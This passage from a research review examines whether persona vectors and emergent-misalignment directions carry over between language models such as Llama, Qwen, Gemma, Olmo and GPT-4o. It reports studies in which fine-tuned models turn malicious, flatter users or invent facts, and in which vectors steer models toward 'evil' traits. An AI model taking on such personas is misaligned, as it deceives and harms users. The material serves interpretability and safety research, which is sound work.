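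This is good evidence that a failed match can hide shared structure, though Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that it explains every unstable feature. The stable region is also not very small, since the unstable features spread over the equivalent of 59% to 65% of the available dimensions (compared with about 80% for stable features). A random subspace of that size would capture around 60% of the variance of an arbitrary set of directions. The stronger evidence is that a subspace from another seed did nearly as well as the autoencoder's own, including when Gerasimov and colleagues kept only its leading directions.

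More training data makes individual features more reproducible, but probably not fully reproducible. Ghosh and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens, using the same strict definition of a shared feature as Paulo and Belrose. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 2B.

| Training tokens | Shared features, TopK variant | Shared features, ReLU |
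|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

The autoencoders trained on 50 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, so good reconstruction does not mean that the features are reproducible. The percentages may also be higher than different seeds would give. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the feature has the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests the autoencoders started from the same weights.

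Gerasimov and colleagues used 10 billion tokens, 20 times as many as that reference, and still found about 8% of features in GPT-2 to be unstable. By then the curve had nearly levelled off. Ghosh and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this. They prove that autoencoders trained on more and more data will converge on the same features if, among other conditions, only one dictionary is best. When several are equally good, as with the features in the plane, more data does not determine which one an autoencoder learns.

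### A persona subspace or a persona feature

Persona vectors avoid part of this problem because they are computed without an autoencoder, which would add its own random starting point. For example, Yoo and colleagues computed the Assistant Axis in two separate runs on the same model and got nearly identical results. The instability of autoencoder features is therefore not evidence that persona vectors are unstable. That instability matters most for claims about particular features, such as those researchers have linked to a misaligned persona in GPT-4o. Failing to find the same feature in another model is only weak evidence that the persona is absent there.

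It is safer to expect two models to share a low-dimensional persona subspace than a particular persona feature, partly because the subspace claim is logically weaker and so at least as likely to be true. If a linear map carries every persona feature in one model onto a counterpart in another, it also carries over the subspace they span, but the subspaces can match even when the individual features don't.

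Most of the evidence that such a subspace is shared comes from concepts other than personas. Lan and colleagues compared different models but matched words for people, emotions, dates and countries. Gerasimov and colleagues studied subspaces in one model at a time, so they didn't test whether anything carries over to a network with different coordinates. Their unstable features were also mostly about the surface of the text, such as words starting with "Tor". Features for phrases and broader meanings were more likely to be stable, so persona features could be more reproducible than the average feature, but none of these studies tested this.

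The most direct evidence is still Lu and colleagues' comparison of role components in Gemma, Qwen and Llama. The weaker agreement on later components may understate how much of a subspace the models share, because components with similar variance can mix. For example, if two components account for equal variance in both models, but one model's pair is rotated by 45 degrees within the same plane, each component would correlate at only about 0.71 with its counterpart, even though the two planes are identical.

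Canonical correlation could test whether Gemma and Qwen share a persona subspace even though their second and third components differ. A researcher could take the role loadings on the first five components in each model and find the linear combinations that correlate most strongly between the models. This needs no new autoencoders and no map between the models' activations. If four or five of the resulting correlations were high, and much higher than after shuffling the roles, the models would share most of a persona subspace. If only one was high, there would be little evidence of a shared subspace beyond the main axis, which runs from consultants to ghosts.

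Even a perfect result would support a weaker claim than structure transfer, because two models can share a plane and still arrange the characters differently within it, as models A and C do. Researchers who knew only that a new model had the same persona subspace would know which few dimensions to search for a harmful character. To find it, they would still need either that model's activations or a map that carries a known persona vector into the new model. Crosscoders, which learn a single dictionary for two models, are one way to build such a map.

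## Carrying a persona vector from one model into another

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) took vectors for "evil", "sycophantic" and "hallucinating" (making up facts) from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, converted them with a crosscoder, and used the results to steer Qwen3-8B. None of the experiments described earlier moved a persona vector between two separately trained models.

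### A shared dictionary for Llama and Qwen

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder for two models at once. It takes both models' activations on the same piece of text and describes them with a single list of feature strengths, z. Every feature has one direction in Llama, aᵢ, and another in Qwen, qᵢ, so the same list can rebuild both activations:

ĥ_Llama = Σᵢ zᵢ · aᵢ

ĥ_Qwen = Σᵢ zᵢ · qᵢ

If feature 500 responds to insults, a₅₀₀ is the insult direction in Llama and q₅₀₀ is the one in Qwen. The dictionary pairs directions even if the two models differ in width or coordinates.

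Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers, half from web pages and half from chatbot conversations. Llama and Qwen split text into different tokens, so the researchers first matched stretches of text, then paired the activations at the last token of each stretch. Where one model has a single token for "1989" and the other has "198" and "9", they paired the activation at "1989" with the one at "9". The crosscoder has 131,072 features and explains about 82% of the variance in the activations. The researchers mainly wanted to find differences between the models, so they reserved 5% of the features for each model and let the two share the other 90%.

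To translate a persona vector, they computed its cosine wᵢ with the Llama direction of every shared feature and kept the ten features with the highest values. The translated vector is a weighted average of those features' Qwen directions:

v_Qwen = Σᵢ wᵢ · qᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

Finally, they rescaled the resulting vector to the length of the original. If they had kept only two features, with cosines of 0.4 and 0.2, the result would be two-thirds of the first feature's Qwen direction plus one-third of the second's, rescaled to that length.

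| Trait | Closest shared feature (cosine) | Others among the ten | Llama with the original vector | Qwen with the translated vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | Torture, sexual violence and sadism (0.35) | Manipulation, fraud, attempts to bypass safety measures | Dark and nihilistic | Manipulative and predatory |
| Sycophantic | First-person emotional language and narcissism (0.38) | Sarcasm, marketing, offers of help | Excessive agreement and flattery | Excessive agreement and flattery |
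| Hallucinating | Formal or technical writing (0.26) | Corporate language, numbered lists, satirical news | Invented Nobel prizewinners | Invented Nobel prizewinners |

All three translated vectors pushed Qwen roughly the way the originals pushed Llama, although the evil character came out somewhat different.

No feature in the dictionary had a cosine above 0.38 with any of the persona vectors. Jiralerspong and Bricken take this as evidence that the vectors were new to the crosscoder, which makes translating them a fairer test. But the low cosines also mean the translation discards part of each vector. If the ten Llama directions were at right angles to one another, they would account for about 73% of the squared length of the evil vector, 62% of the sycophantic one and 54% of the hallucinating one. Directions for torture and for violence probably overlap, so the real shares are likely lower.

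### Persona transfer or general disruption

Jiralerspong and Bricken present sample responses for each trait, but they report no trait scores, no steering with random vectors and no comparison with persona vectors extracted from Qwen itself. So they did not rule out that steering with any vector of the same size would have changed Qwen in a similar way.

This explanation is unlikely for flattery and predatory menace, which are specific behaviours. Random vectors also had almost no effect on trait scores when Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried them in OLMo-3. The hallucination result is more doubtful, because a model damaged in almost any way might get facts wrong. The features behind the translated vector also mostly concern formal writing and lists, so they could make Qwen's answer sound authoritative without causing its errors.

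Another experiment in the same paper used a separately trained linear map to transfer a Llama feature for floating islands into Qwen. Under strong steering, Llama called itself a floating island resort, while Qwen repeated that "the user is the user". A vector from one model can therefore severely disrupt another model's output without keeping its original meaning.

The translation selects features by what they respond to, so random vectors would not be a sufficient control. Any ten features about torture, manipulation and fraud would probably make Qwen sound evil, even if they were chosen without a persona vector. A researcher could test this by choosing ten features from their written descriptions alone and steering Qwen with their average. If that worked as well as the translated vector, the experiment would be evidence that the two models share topics, a weaker claim than that they share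 a persona. The choice of features could also change with the crosscoder's random seed, as it does for ordinary autoencoders.

### Fitting a linear map

The crosscoder translation is not a linear map, because the choice of the ten features depends on the vector. Fitting a map directly is simpler. From the activations of models A and B on the same texts, a researcher finds the matrix M and offset b that minimise the total squared error:

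Σ ‖h_B − M·h_A − b‖²

This is ordinary least squares. For two models of width 4,096, M has nearly 17 million entries, so researchers usually add a penalty on large entries (ridge regression) to stop the map from fitting noise.

Orthogonal Procrustes is a stricter alternative that allows M to be only a rotation or a reflection. The researcher multiplies the two models' centred activations to get a cross-covariance matrix and factors it as U·S·Vᵀ, where U and V only rotate or reflect and S only stretches. The best-fitting M is U·Vᵀ, which leaves out the stretching. When the models differ in width, the same formula gives the nearest equivalent to a rotation or reflection, though a map into a narrower model has to drop some dimensions.

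A least-squares map usually fits better, but a rotation that fits well is stronger evidence that two models share a geometry. In the earlier example of the pirate, the auditor and the toddler, a Procrustes rotation could map model A's persona vectors onto B's but not onto C's, while a least-squares map could do both. If both methods mapped persona vectors equally well between two real models, the vectors would probably be arranged similarly in both.

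### Why probes and steering vectors need different maps

A steering vector v is a displacement. Adding it to an activation h in model A moves the activation's image in model B from M·h + b to M·(h + v) + b. The offset b cancels in the difference, leaving M·v, so the forward map carries the steering vector into model B.

A probe w turns an activation into a score, wᵀ·h_A. In model B the researcher has only h_B, and must first convert it back to A's coordinates with a reverse map, h_A ≈ R·h_B + c. The score then becomes:

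wᵀ·(R·h_B + c) = (Rᵀ·w)ᵀ·h_B + constant

The probe to use in B is therefore Rᵀ·w, where Rᵀ is the transpose of the reverse map. The constant shifts every score equally, so it does not change the ranking of the texts. When R is the exact inverse of M, this is the rule from Yao and colleagues given earlier.

Suppose the forward map is diag(2, 0.5), which doubles the first coordinate and halves the second. Its exact inverse is diag(0.5, 2). The vector (1, 1) in model A then has two different counterparts in model B:

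| Use in model B | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | forward map | (2, 0.5) |
| Probing | transpose of the reverse map | (0.5, 2) |

Their cosine is (2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2) / (2² + 0.5²) = 2 / 4.25, or 0.47, so the angle between them is about 62 degrees.

Using the steering vector as a probe, or the probe as a steering vector, gives the wrong result. In model A, the probe (1, 1) gives the activations (3, 1) and (1, 3) the same score of 4. In model B these activations become (6, 0.5) and (2, 1.5). The correct probe, (0.5, 2), still scores both at 4, but the steering vector (2, 0.5) would score them at 12.25 and 4.75. Steering with the probe by adding (0.5, 2) in model B is equivalent to adding (0.25, 4) in model A, which mostly changes the second coordinate.

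A persona vector used for both monitoring and steering in one model becomes two different vectors in another, unless the map between the models is a rotation. Activation capping, for example, uses the Assistant Axis both to measure the projection and to correct it. A capping rule carried into another model would need the probe version of the axis for the measurement and the steering version for the correction.

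In practice, researchers fit the reverse map separately, and it is not the exact inverse of the forward map. In one dimension, if each model's activations had a variance of 1 and predicted half the variance in the other's, the best-fit slope would be 0.71 in both directions. Mapping an activation to the other model and back would then halve it.

### How much probes and steering vectors keep

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, applied both rules to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. They tested truthfulness and sentiment rather than personas, but their steering vectors, like persona vectors, are differences between two means. They fitted ridge maps in each direction on 12,800 neutral texts (6,400 sentences, each in full and cut in half), so the fitting data included no examples labelled true, false, positive or negative.

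They scored a probe by the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Retention is the carried probe's margin above 0.5 divided by that of the target's own probe. If the target's own probe scores 0.96 and the carried one scores 0.90, retention is 0.40 / 0.46, or 87%. For steering, they divided the effect of the carried vector by the effect of the target's own. They compared the two vectors at the same level of side effects, because a vector could otherwise appear better just by disturbing the model more. They measured side effects by how much steering changed the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences.

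| From and to | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama to Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen to Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance, while steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the target's own effect. Steering kept less than probing in 11 of the 12 cases. But before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker had defined strong sharing as at least 80% and weak sharing as under 50%, and nine cases are inconclusive by those criteria. In one of the other three (truthfulness from Llama to Gemma), the models share the probe but not the steering vector. In the remaining two, the sentiment cases with Qwen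 as the target, they share both.

The gap between probing and steering may be smaller than it looks. The target's own probes score 0.96 to 0.98, which is close to the maximum. A carried probe can therefore lose a third of its ability to separate the two classes and still keep about 85% by this measure. On a scale without that maximum, probes kept 65% to 79% and beat steering in nine of the 12 cases. The cases are not independent, since each model is the source or the target in eight of them. Some of the steering loss may also come from the maps, which explained 48% to 70% of the variance on neutral text but only 13% to 47% on the texts used to test the concepts.

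The experiment much more clearly supports using separate rules for probes and steering vectors. When Sadeghi and Becker carried probes into Gemma with the steering rule, the probes kept between −10% and 17% of their performance, which is close to guessing or slightly worse. Steering vectors carried out of Gemma with the probe rule had almost no effect. A researcher who used the wrong rule could easily conclude that the models have nothing in common.

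Their best probes adjusted the difference between class means for how widely the examples within each class were spread. Without this adjustment, Gemma's truthfulness and sentiment vectors steered Gemma well but scored only about 0.6 as probes, and they were just as poor at detecting these concepts in the other models. A persona vector that works for steering might therefore be a bad monitor even in the model it came from.

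Rotations carried probes about as well as ridge maps did in 10 of the 12 cases. They did worse in the other two, both for sentiment in Gemma, keeping 57% and 76% where the ridge maps kept 86% and 91%. Sadeghi and Becker did not steer with the rotated vectors. Murphy and Brostow steered with rotated directions for single words and found little loss, but it is unknown whether this holds for personas.

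Two of the cases confirm that steering is a lenient test. The sentiment vectors from Llama and Qwen had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own vector, yet they steered Gemma 72% and 70% as strongly as that vector did. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that most of the length of Gemma's vector lies along directions unrelated to sentiment.

They also tested a direction for "unknown", which makes a model more likely to admit that it can't answer. This is perhaps closer to a character trait, and the gap was wider, with probes keeping 89% to 96% and steering keeping 30% to 79%. When they steered each model with its own vector, the models gave up 18 to 44 percentage points more of their uncertain wrong answers. Random vectors with the same side effect had an effect of 1 to 9 points. Stronger random steering changed more of these answers, so uncertain answers seem to change under almost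 any steering, which is another reason to use a random-vector control for the hallucinating persona.

### Directions that do not survive the trip

An average retention figure can hide complete failures. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps between small and large models of the same family. This should be an easy case because the two are trained on the same data. They trained the forward and reverse maps together, with a penalty that pushes each towards the inverse of the other.

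Vectors that make Gemma 2 answer in a particular language worked on average when carried between its 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions, but most individual languages showed either close to the full effect or close to none. More common languages tended to transfer better. Vectors for following formatting instructions gave weaker results. If persona traits behaved like the languages, keeping 60% of the effect on average could mean that six traits in ten transferred and four did not, so a study would need to report each trait separately.

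Chen and colleagues also tested how faithful the maps were by running the early layers of one model, using the map to convert the activations, and finishing with the later layers of the other. From GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, the combined model predicted text almost exactly as well as the small model alone. But a map between models in the same family isn't always good. From the smaller Gemma to the larger, the combined model did clearly worse than either model alone (a loss of 3.28, against 2.52 and 2.36).

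A map from a narrow model into a wider one also can reach no more dimensions than the narrow model has. If the widths are 4,096 and 12,000, at least 7,904 of the wider model's dimensions are out of reach. If the wider model represents part of a character in those dimensions, no vector mapped from the narrow model can represent that part.

Traits specific to one company's model might be the hardest to carry into another. Jiralerspong and Bricken used model stitching to check whether features their crosscoder had assigned to a single model were exclusive to it. They steered one model with the original feature and the other with the mapped version, and a judge compared the effects. Features for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and for American exceptionalism in Llama received the highest possible score for exclusivity. So did a feature in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b that makes the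 model say it is ChatGPT, an identity that is part of its assistant persona.

This would matter a great deal if the exclusivity score were reliable, but features for hiking trails, severe winter weather and leap years received the same top score. There is no obvious reason for Llama and Qwen to represent hiking trails differently. The map may have failed on these features, or the steering may have been too crude to reveal the match. Jiralerspong and Bricken also caution that calling a feature exclusive is a claim about representation, and that the other model may well know the concept. A failed transfer, like a failed match between autoencoder features, is therefore weak evidence that two models differ.

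### Emotion vectors and the choice of texts

A single vector reveals little about structure. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) carried six related emotion vectors between models: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They extracted the vectors from three models that read both images and text (Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Ministral-3-8B), using stories, photographs of faces and synthetic images.

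Vectors for the same emotion in Ministral and Qwen had cosines near zero, as expected for models with unrelated coordinates. Xing and colleagues then fitted a rotation to five pairs of emotion vectors and used it to predict the sixth. The average cosine with the correct vector rose to 0.31, while control vectors stayed near zero. The prediction can work only if the sixth emotion relates to the other five similarly in both models, so the result is modest evidence of structure transfer.

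Maps fitted to whole activations did better, even though they used no emotion vectors or emotion labels. For vectors taken from photographs of faces, a map fitted on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, gave an average cosine of 0.47, while one fitted on neutral faces gave 0.70. The neutral faces show no strong emotion, but they are much more like the test images than everyday photographs are. Similarly, Sadeghi and Becker's maps fit neutral sentences better than the texts used to test their concepts. A map for persona vectors should therefore probably be fitted on assistant conversations, perhaps including some role-play, rather than on encyclopedia text.

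Xing and colleagues also compared the distances among the six emotions. The median correlation was 0.95 between different models given the same stimuli, but 0.66 within the same model given different stimuli. Changing the pictures or stories therefore altered the geometry more than changing the model did. For emotions, this justifies the concern raised earlier about the Assistant Axis, where three models received identical prompts and questions. However, six emotions give only 15 distances, and one unusual set of photographs caused much of the largest variation.

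They report that the mapped vectors also steer the second model. They then averaged the aligned vectors from the three models and used the average to steer two sizes of Gemma 3 whose own vectors were not included in it. However, the steering changed which emotion a model recognised in a photograph of a face, which is different from making it play an angry character. The result makes it more plausible that a group of persona vectors could transfer together, but nobody has yet repeated the test with personas.

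### Who can use a fitted map

Every method in this section requires activations from both models. A researcher who has the target's activations can usually extract the persona vector from them directly, which gives a vector suited to that model instead of an approximation. Direct extraction often takes less compute too. Jiralerspong and Bricken needed about a day on three data-centre GPUs to collect activations and another day on one GPU to train the crosscoder, while Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted each of their persona vectors from 100 prompts.

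A map is still useful when the target model will not produce the examples needed for extraction, as with "evil" in gpt-oss-20b. Zeng and colleagues didn't need a map because their fine-tuned copy shared a base model with the original, but a researcher without such a copy could use one to import an evil vector from Llama. A map also saves work when a researcher has many vectors to transfer. Chen and colleagues found that initializing a large model's autoencoder with one converted from a small model cut the computation by 30% to 50% at high accuracy.

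For a closed model, only the developer can do any of this. An outsider cannot reuse a map fitted between Llama and Qwen, because it contains no information about a third model's coordinates. Outsiders can measure retention across many pairs of open models. If an "evil" vector kept 70% of its effect in every pair, they could reasonably expect a similar result in a frontier model of the same kind. They would be predicting what the developer would find with a fitted map, but would still have no vector for monitoring or steering the model.

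## The misaligned persona as one direction or several

The persona vectors in the transfer experiments came from models that researchers had deliberately prompted to show a trait. A model can also acquire a harmful character by accident, as in emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no mention of the security flaws. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to about 20% of unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

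If every harmful dataset pushes a model towards the same character, separately trained models could plausibly converge on that character too. But if different datasets produce different characters, a researcher who finds a misaligned direction in one open model does not know which of several directions to expect in another model.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports emergent misalignment in models trained on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on a reasoning model, o3-mini, which sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its reasoning. A reward carries much less information than a written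 example, so Wang and colleagues suggest that training draws on a character the model already represents.

They looked for that character by training a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer. They then steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features whose strength had grown most after harmful fine-tuning. Ten features stood out because adding any of them made the original model misaligned and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned, while at most 10% of answers became incoherent.

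The strongest of the ten is a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that have the model play someone else. Its increase perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. It also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the misalignment score was still zero.

Even within GPT-4o, the misaligned models seem to share one component and differ in others. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm. Steering with the toxic feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did produce errors. Models fine-tuned on obviously wrong advice tended to activate the sarcasm features, those fine-tuned on subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement, and those fine-tuned on insecure code had the most distinctive pattern of activation.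 No fine-tuned model showed the same mix of bad behaviour as steering with any single feature produced.

Some features also weaken in misaligned models. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, the feature that weakened most represents an "assistant persona" and responds to instructional, explanatory web pages. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models. Two models could lose the Assistant in the same way but take on different characters, as Gemma, Qwen and Llama did when Lu and colleagues steered them away from the Assistant.

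Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this kind of analysis in four open-weight models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and the assistant's identity. Steering a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found stories about villains and domination.

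The features resemble those in GPT-4o, so the method evidently transfers and the same sorts of character seem to recur. But the resemblance is between descriptions of the features, and two models can both have features for sarcasm and deception yet differ in how far those features are from each other or from the Assistant.

### Convergence among copies of one model

*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) argues for a common direction. They fine-tuned copies of one base model on different harmful datasets, then used differences between mean activations to find a misalignment direction in each copy. Removing a direction taken from one copy also suppressed misalignment in others. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8.

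This is a weaker kind of convergence than the argument from universality requires, because the fine-tuned copies start from the same base model, with the same activation space and the same personas. A few thousand examples can strengthen a misaligned persona that the model learned in pretraining, and if one such persona is especially easy to strengthen, several datasets may all strengthen it.

Suppose the misaligned persona that fine-tuning reaches most easily is a liar in Qwen and a cruel comedian in Llama. Every harmful fine-tune could then converge on its own family's persona. The resulting persona directions would have high cosine similarity within each family, but a researcher who had studied only Qwen would still be wrong to expect the same persona in Llama.

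### Medical advice and insecure code

Li and colleagues dispute that there is a common direction, even within one base model. They extracted directions from fine-tunes of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using datasets that differ in format as well as subject. One dataset trains the model to express unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote advice as code, for example turning a question about blood donation into a request for a function that checks eligibility.

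| Base model | Datasets compared | Mean cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | medical and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Olmo | medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Qwen | medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
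| Qwen | medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The high cosines that Soligo and colleagues found reappear among datasets written as advice or ordinary chat. They disappear when one dataset is code.

The models could still share a misaligned persona despite these numbers, because a direction can include format as well as character. If two directions share a persona component and each adds an unrelated format component of the same length, their cosine is 0.5, close to the 0.46 for the two versions of the medical advice. If the format components point in opposite directions, the cosine is 0 even though the persona component is identical. Comparing only prose answers from both models would help separate a difference in persona from a difference in format.

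A defence that removes a direction found in one misaligned fine-tune can make another fine-tune more misaligned. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. The two directions are nearly at right angles, so removing the insecure-code direction left the medical one almost intact. It seems to have removed something that was restraining the model. Li and colleagues report no comparison with a random direction, so it is unclear how much of the rise is specific to insecure code.

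### Is the change a persona at all?

Li and colleagues go further and argue that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona. Their evidence is that fine-tuned models' answers scored higher for evil when the prompt was closer to the training data. Before fine-tuning, they measured each test prompt's distance from the average training prompt in the base model's activation space. After fine-tuning, a judge model scored the answers for evil. The rank correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

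They then used four models to compare fine-tuning on insecure code with two other ways of producing evil answers: a system prompt telling the model to be evil, and eight examples of evil answers placed before the question. They reason that if fine-tuning simply switched on an evil persona, all three methods should show the same pattern.

| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Evil system prompt | Eight evil examples |
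|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The average correlation with distance for the evil system prompt is close to zero (−0.08) because strong correlations in opposite directions largely cancel out. In Olmo, one of the four models, the correlation is as strong for the evil prompt as for fine-tuning, so the test does not distinguish a prompted persona from emergent misalignment in that model.

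The test also assumes that a persona would appear equally in every context. A system prompt applies to whatever question follows, so its effect should not depend on how similar that question is to some set of coding examples. But a persona learned from coding examples might well appear more often in similar contexts. On the persona selection account, fine-tuning changes the model's estimate of who is speaking, and that estimate can depend on the prompt. The results therefore count against a misaligned persona that appears equally in every context, but they are compatible with one that appears more in some contexts than others.

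A more direct test would measure how fine-tuning shifts activations on near and distant prompts, and compare each shift with an "evil" persona vector from the same base model. The persona explanation would remain viable if the shifts pointed along that vector and only shrank with distance, but if they pointed in a different direction, Li and colleagues would be right.

### Seeds, datasets and a transplant

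Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, measured how much a direction changes when only the random seed of the fine-tuning run changes. They worked with the Qwen2.5 family. Directions from separate runs on insecure code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, which is about as much agreement as anyone could expect between two datasets. The actual agreement between datasets was much lower:

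| Datasets compared | Cosine after whitening |
|---|---|
| Insecure code and medical advice | 0.27 (0.18 to 0.30, depending on the seed) |
| Medical and financial advice | 0.12 |
| Insecure code and extreme-sports advice | 0.11 |
| Medical and extreme-sports advice | 0.10 |
| Financial and extreme-sports advice | 0.04 |
| Insecure code and financial advice | 0.03 |

Whitening rescales the activation space so that ordinary activations vary equally in every direction. Without it, the few directions that account for much of the variation in a model's activations can make unrelated vectors look similar. For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8. If activations typically vary three times as much along the first coordinate as along the second, whitening turns the vectors into (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. Similarly, Drake and Eberstadt found that whitening reduced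 the cosine between the vectors for financial and sports advice from 0.57 to 0.04.

All six values in the table are higher than those for a direction unrelated to misalignment, so the datasets have something in common. Drake and Eberstadt describe a partly shared subspace in which each dataset has a largely separate direction. This agrees with Li and colleagues' conclusion that there is no universal direction, but the two studies disagree about which datasets are similar. In Olmo, medical advice is close to financial advice and far from insecure code, whereas in Qwen, medical advice and insecure code are the closest pair. The studies could disagree because one uses raw cosines and the other whitened ones, or because their base models differ.

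The right measure depends on the purpose, and behaviour helps check both. In a Qwen model trained on medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction reduced misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%. Removing a random direction left the rate near 22%, and removing the insecure-code direction did not eliminate the misalignment either. So a cosine similarity of up to 0.30 between two datasets' directions was too low for removing one direction to correct the misalignment caused by training on the other dataset.

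Drake and Eberstadt also added a misalignment direction from one Qwen2.5 checkpoint to a second that shared its pretraining but not its fine-tuning. The second checkpoint then gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same length. The 2.83% figure comes from three of the four fine-tuning seeds, because the fourth model gave too few misaligned answers to define a direction. In a larger run with one seed, the rate of misaligned answers was 3.55% with the misalignment direction and 0.38% with a sentiment direction, so the effect is small but specific to the misalignment direction.

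The two checkpoints in what they call a cross-model transplant share roughly the same coordinates, as the OLMo-3 checkpoints did. The result therefore gives little indication of whether the direction would work in Llama if it were transferred there with a fitted map.

### The fine-tuning method matters too

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to each weight matrix while leaving the original weights unchanged. The rank is the number of independent directions the addition can use. After LoRA training on insecure code, 3.41% of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.34% after full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. Full fine-tuning also moved the activations slightly away from the misaligned persona. When Drake and Eberstadt varied the rank in a separate experiment, the share of misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1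 to 1.3% at rank 64.

They suggest that a small update is too limited to teach the model insecure coding as a separate skill, so the model uses a character it already has. A larger update can teach the skill directly. This cannot be the whole explanation, because full fine-tuning on bad medical advice still produced about 22% misaligned answers. They think bad medical advice is so close to general misalignment that a model that learns it directly still becomes misaligned more generally.

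Comparisons between base models therefore have to use the same fine-tuning method. If one group fine-tuned Llama with LoRA and another fine-tuned all of Qwen's weights, the first might find a misaligned persona and the second might not, even if the two base models had the same persona geometry.

For a fair comparison, researchers could fine-tune Llama and Qwen in the same way on ten harmful datasets, half of them code and half advice, and extract a direction for each dataset. That would give 45 pairwise cosines per model. If Llama's cosines correlated strongly with Qwen's, both before and after whitening, that would be direct evidence of structure transfer for misaligned personas. The cosines themselves would not need to be high, because two models could each have several misaligned directions and still arrange them in the same way.

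### Shared attention heads

Different computations could also produce the same direction. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for common components in three LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the activations towards the misalignment direction.

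Three of the 368 heads ranked in the top five for all three fine-tunes. If every head were equally likely to rank highly, that overlap would almost never happen by chance. The researchers then replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with those from the original model.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads in the same layers |
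|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly contribute to the misalignment, particularly in the financial and sports models, although the test used only nine prompts. The heads are also partly interchangeable. Haseeb and Tahir moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model into another, which restored 59% to 119% of the original effect on which of two fixed answers the model preferred.

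All three datasets consist of advice, and Li and colleagues also found similar directions with advice data, so the result does not settle the dispute about insecure code. The comparison also relies on the shared base model. Head 4 in layer 21 is the same component in every copy of Qwen2.5-3B, but those numbers do not identify a matching head in Llama. Trott found that the positions of similar heads varied even between random seeds of the same small model. Haseeb and Tahir say that their result does not establish that the heads recur in other architectures or training seeds.

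### Traits hidden in numbers

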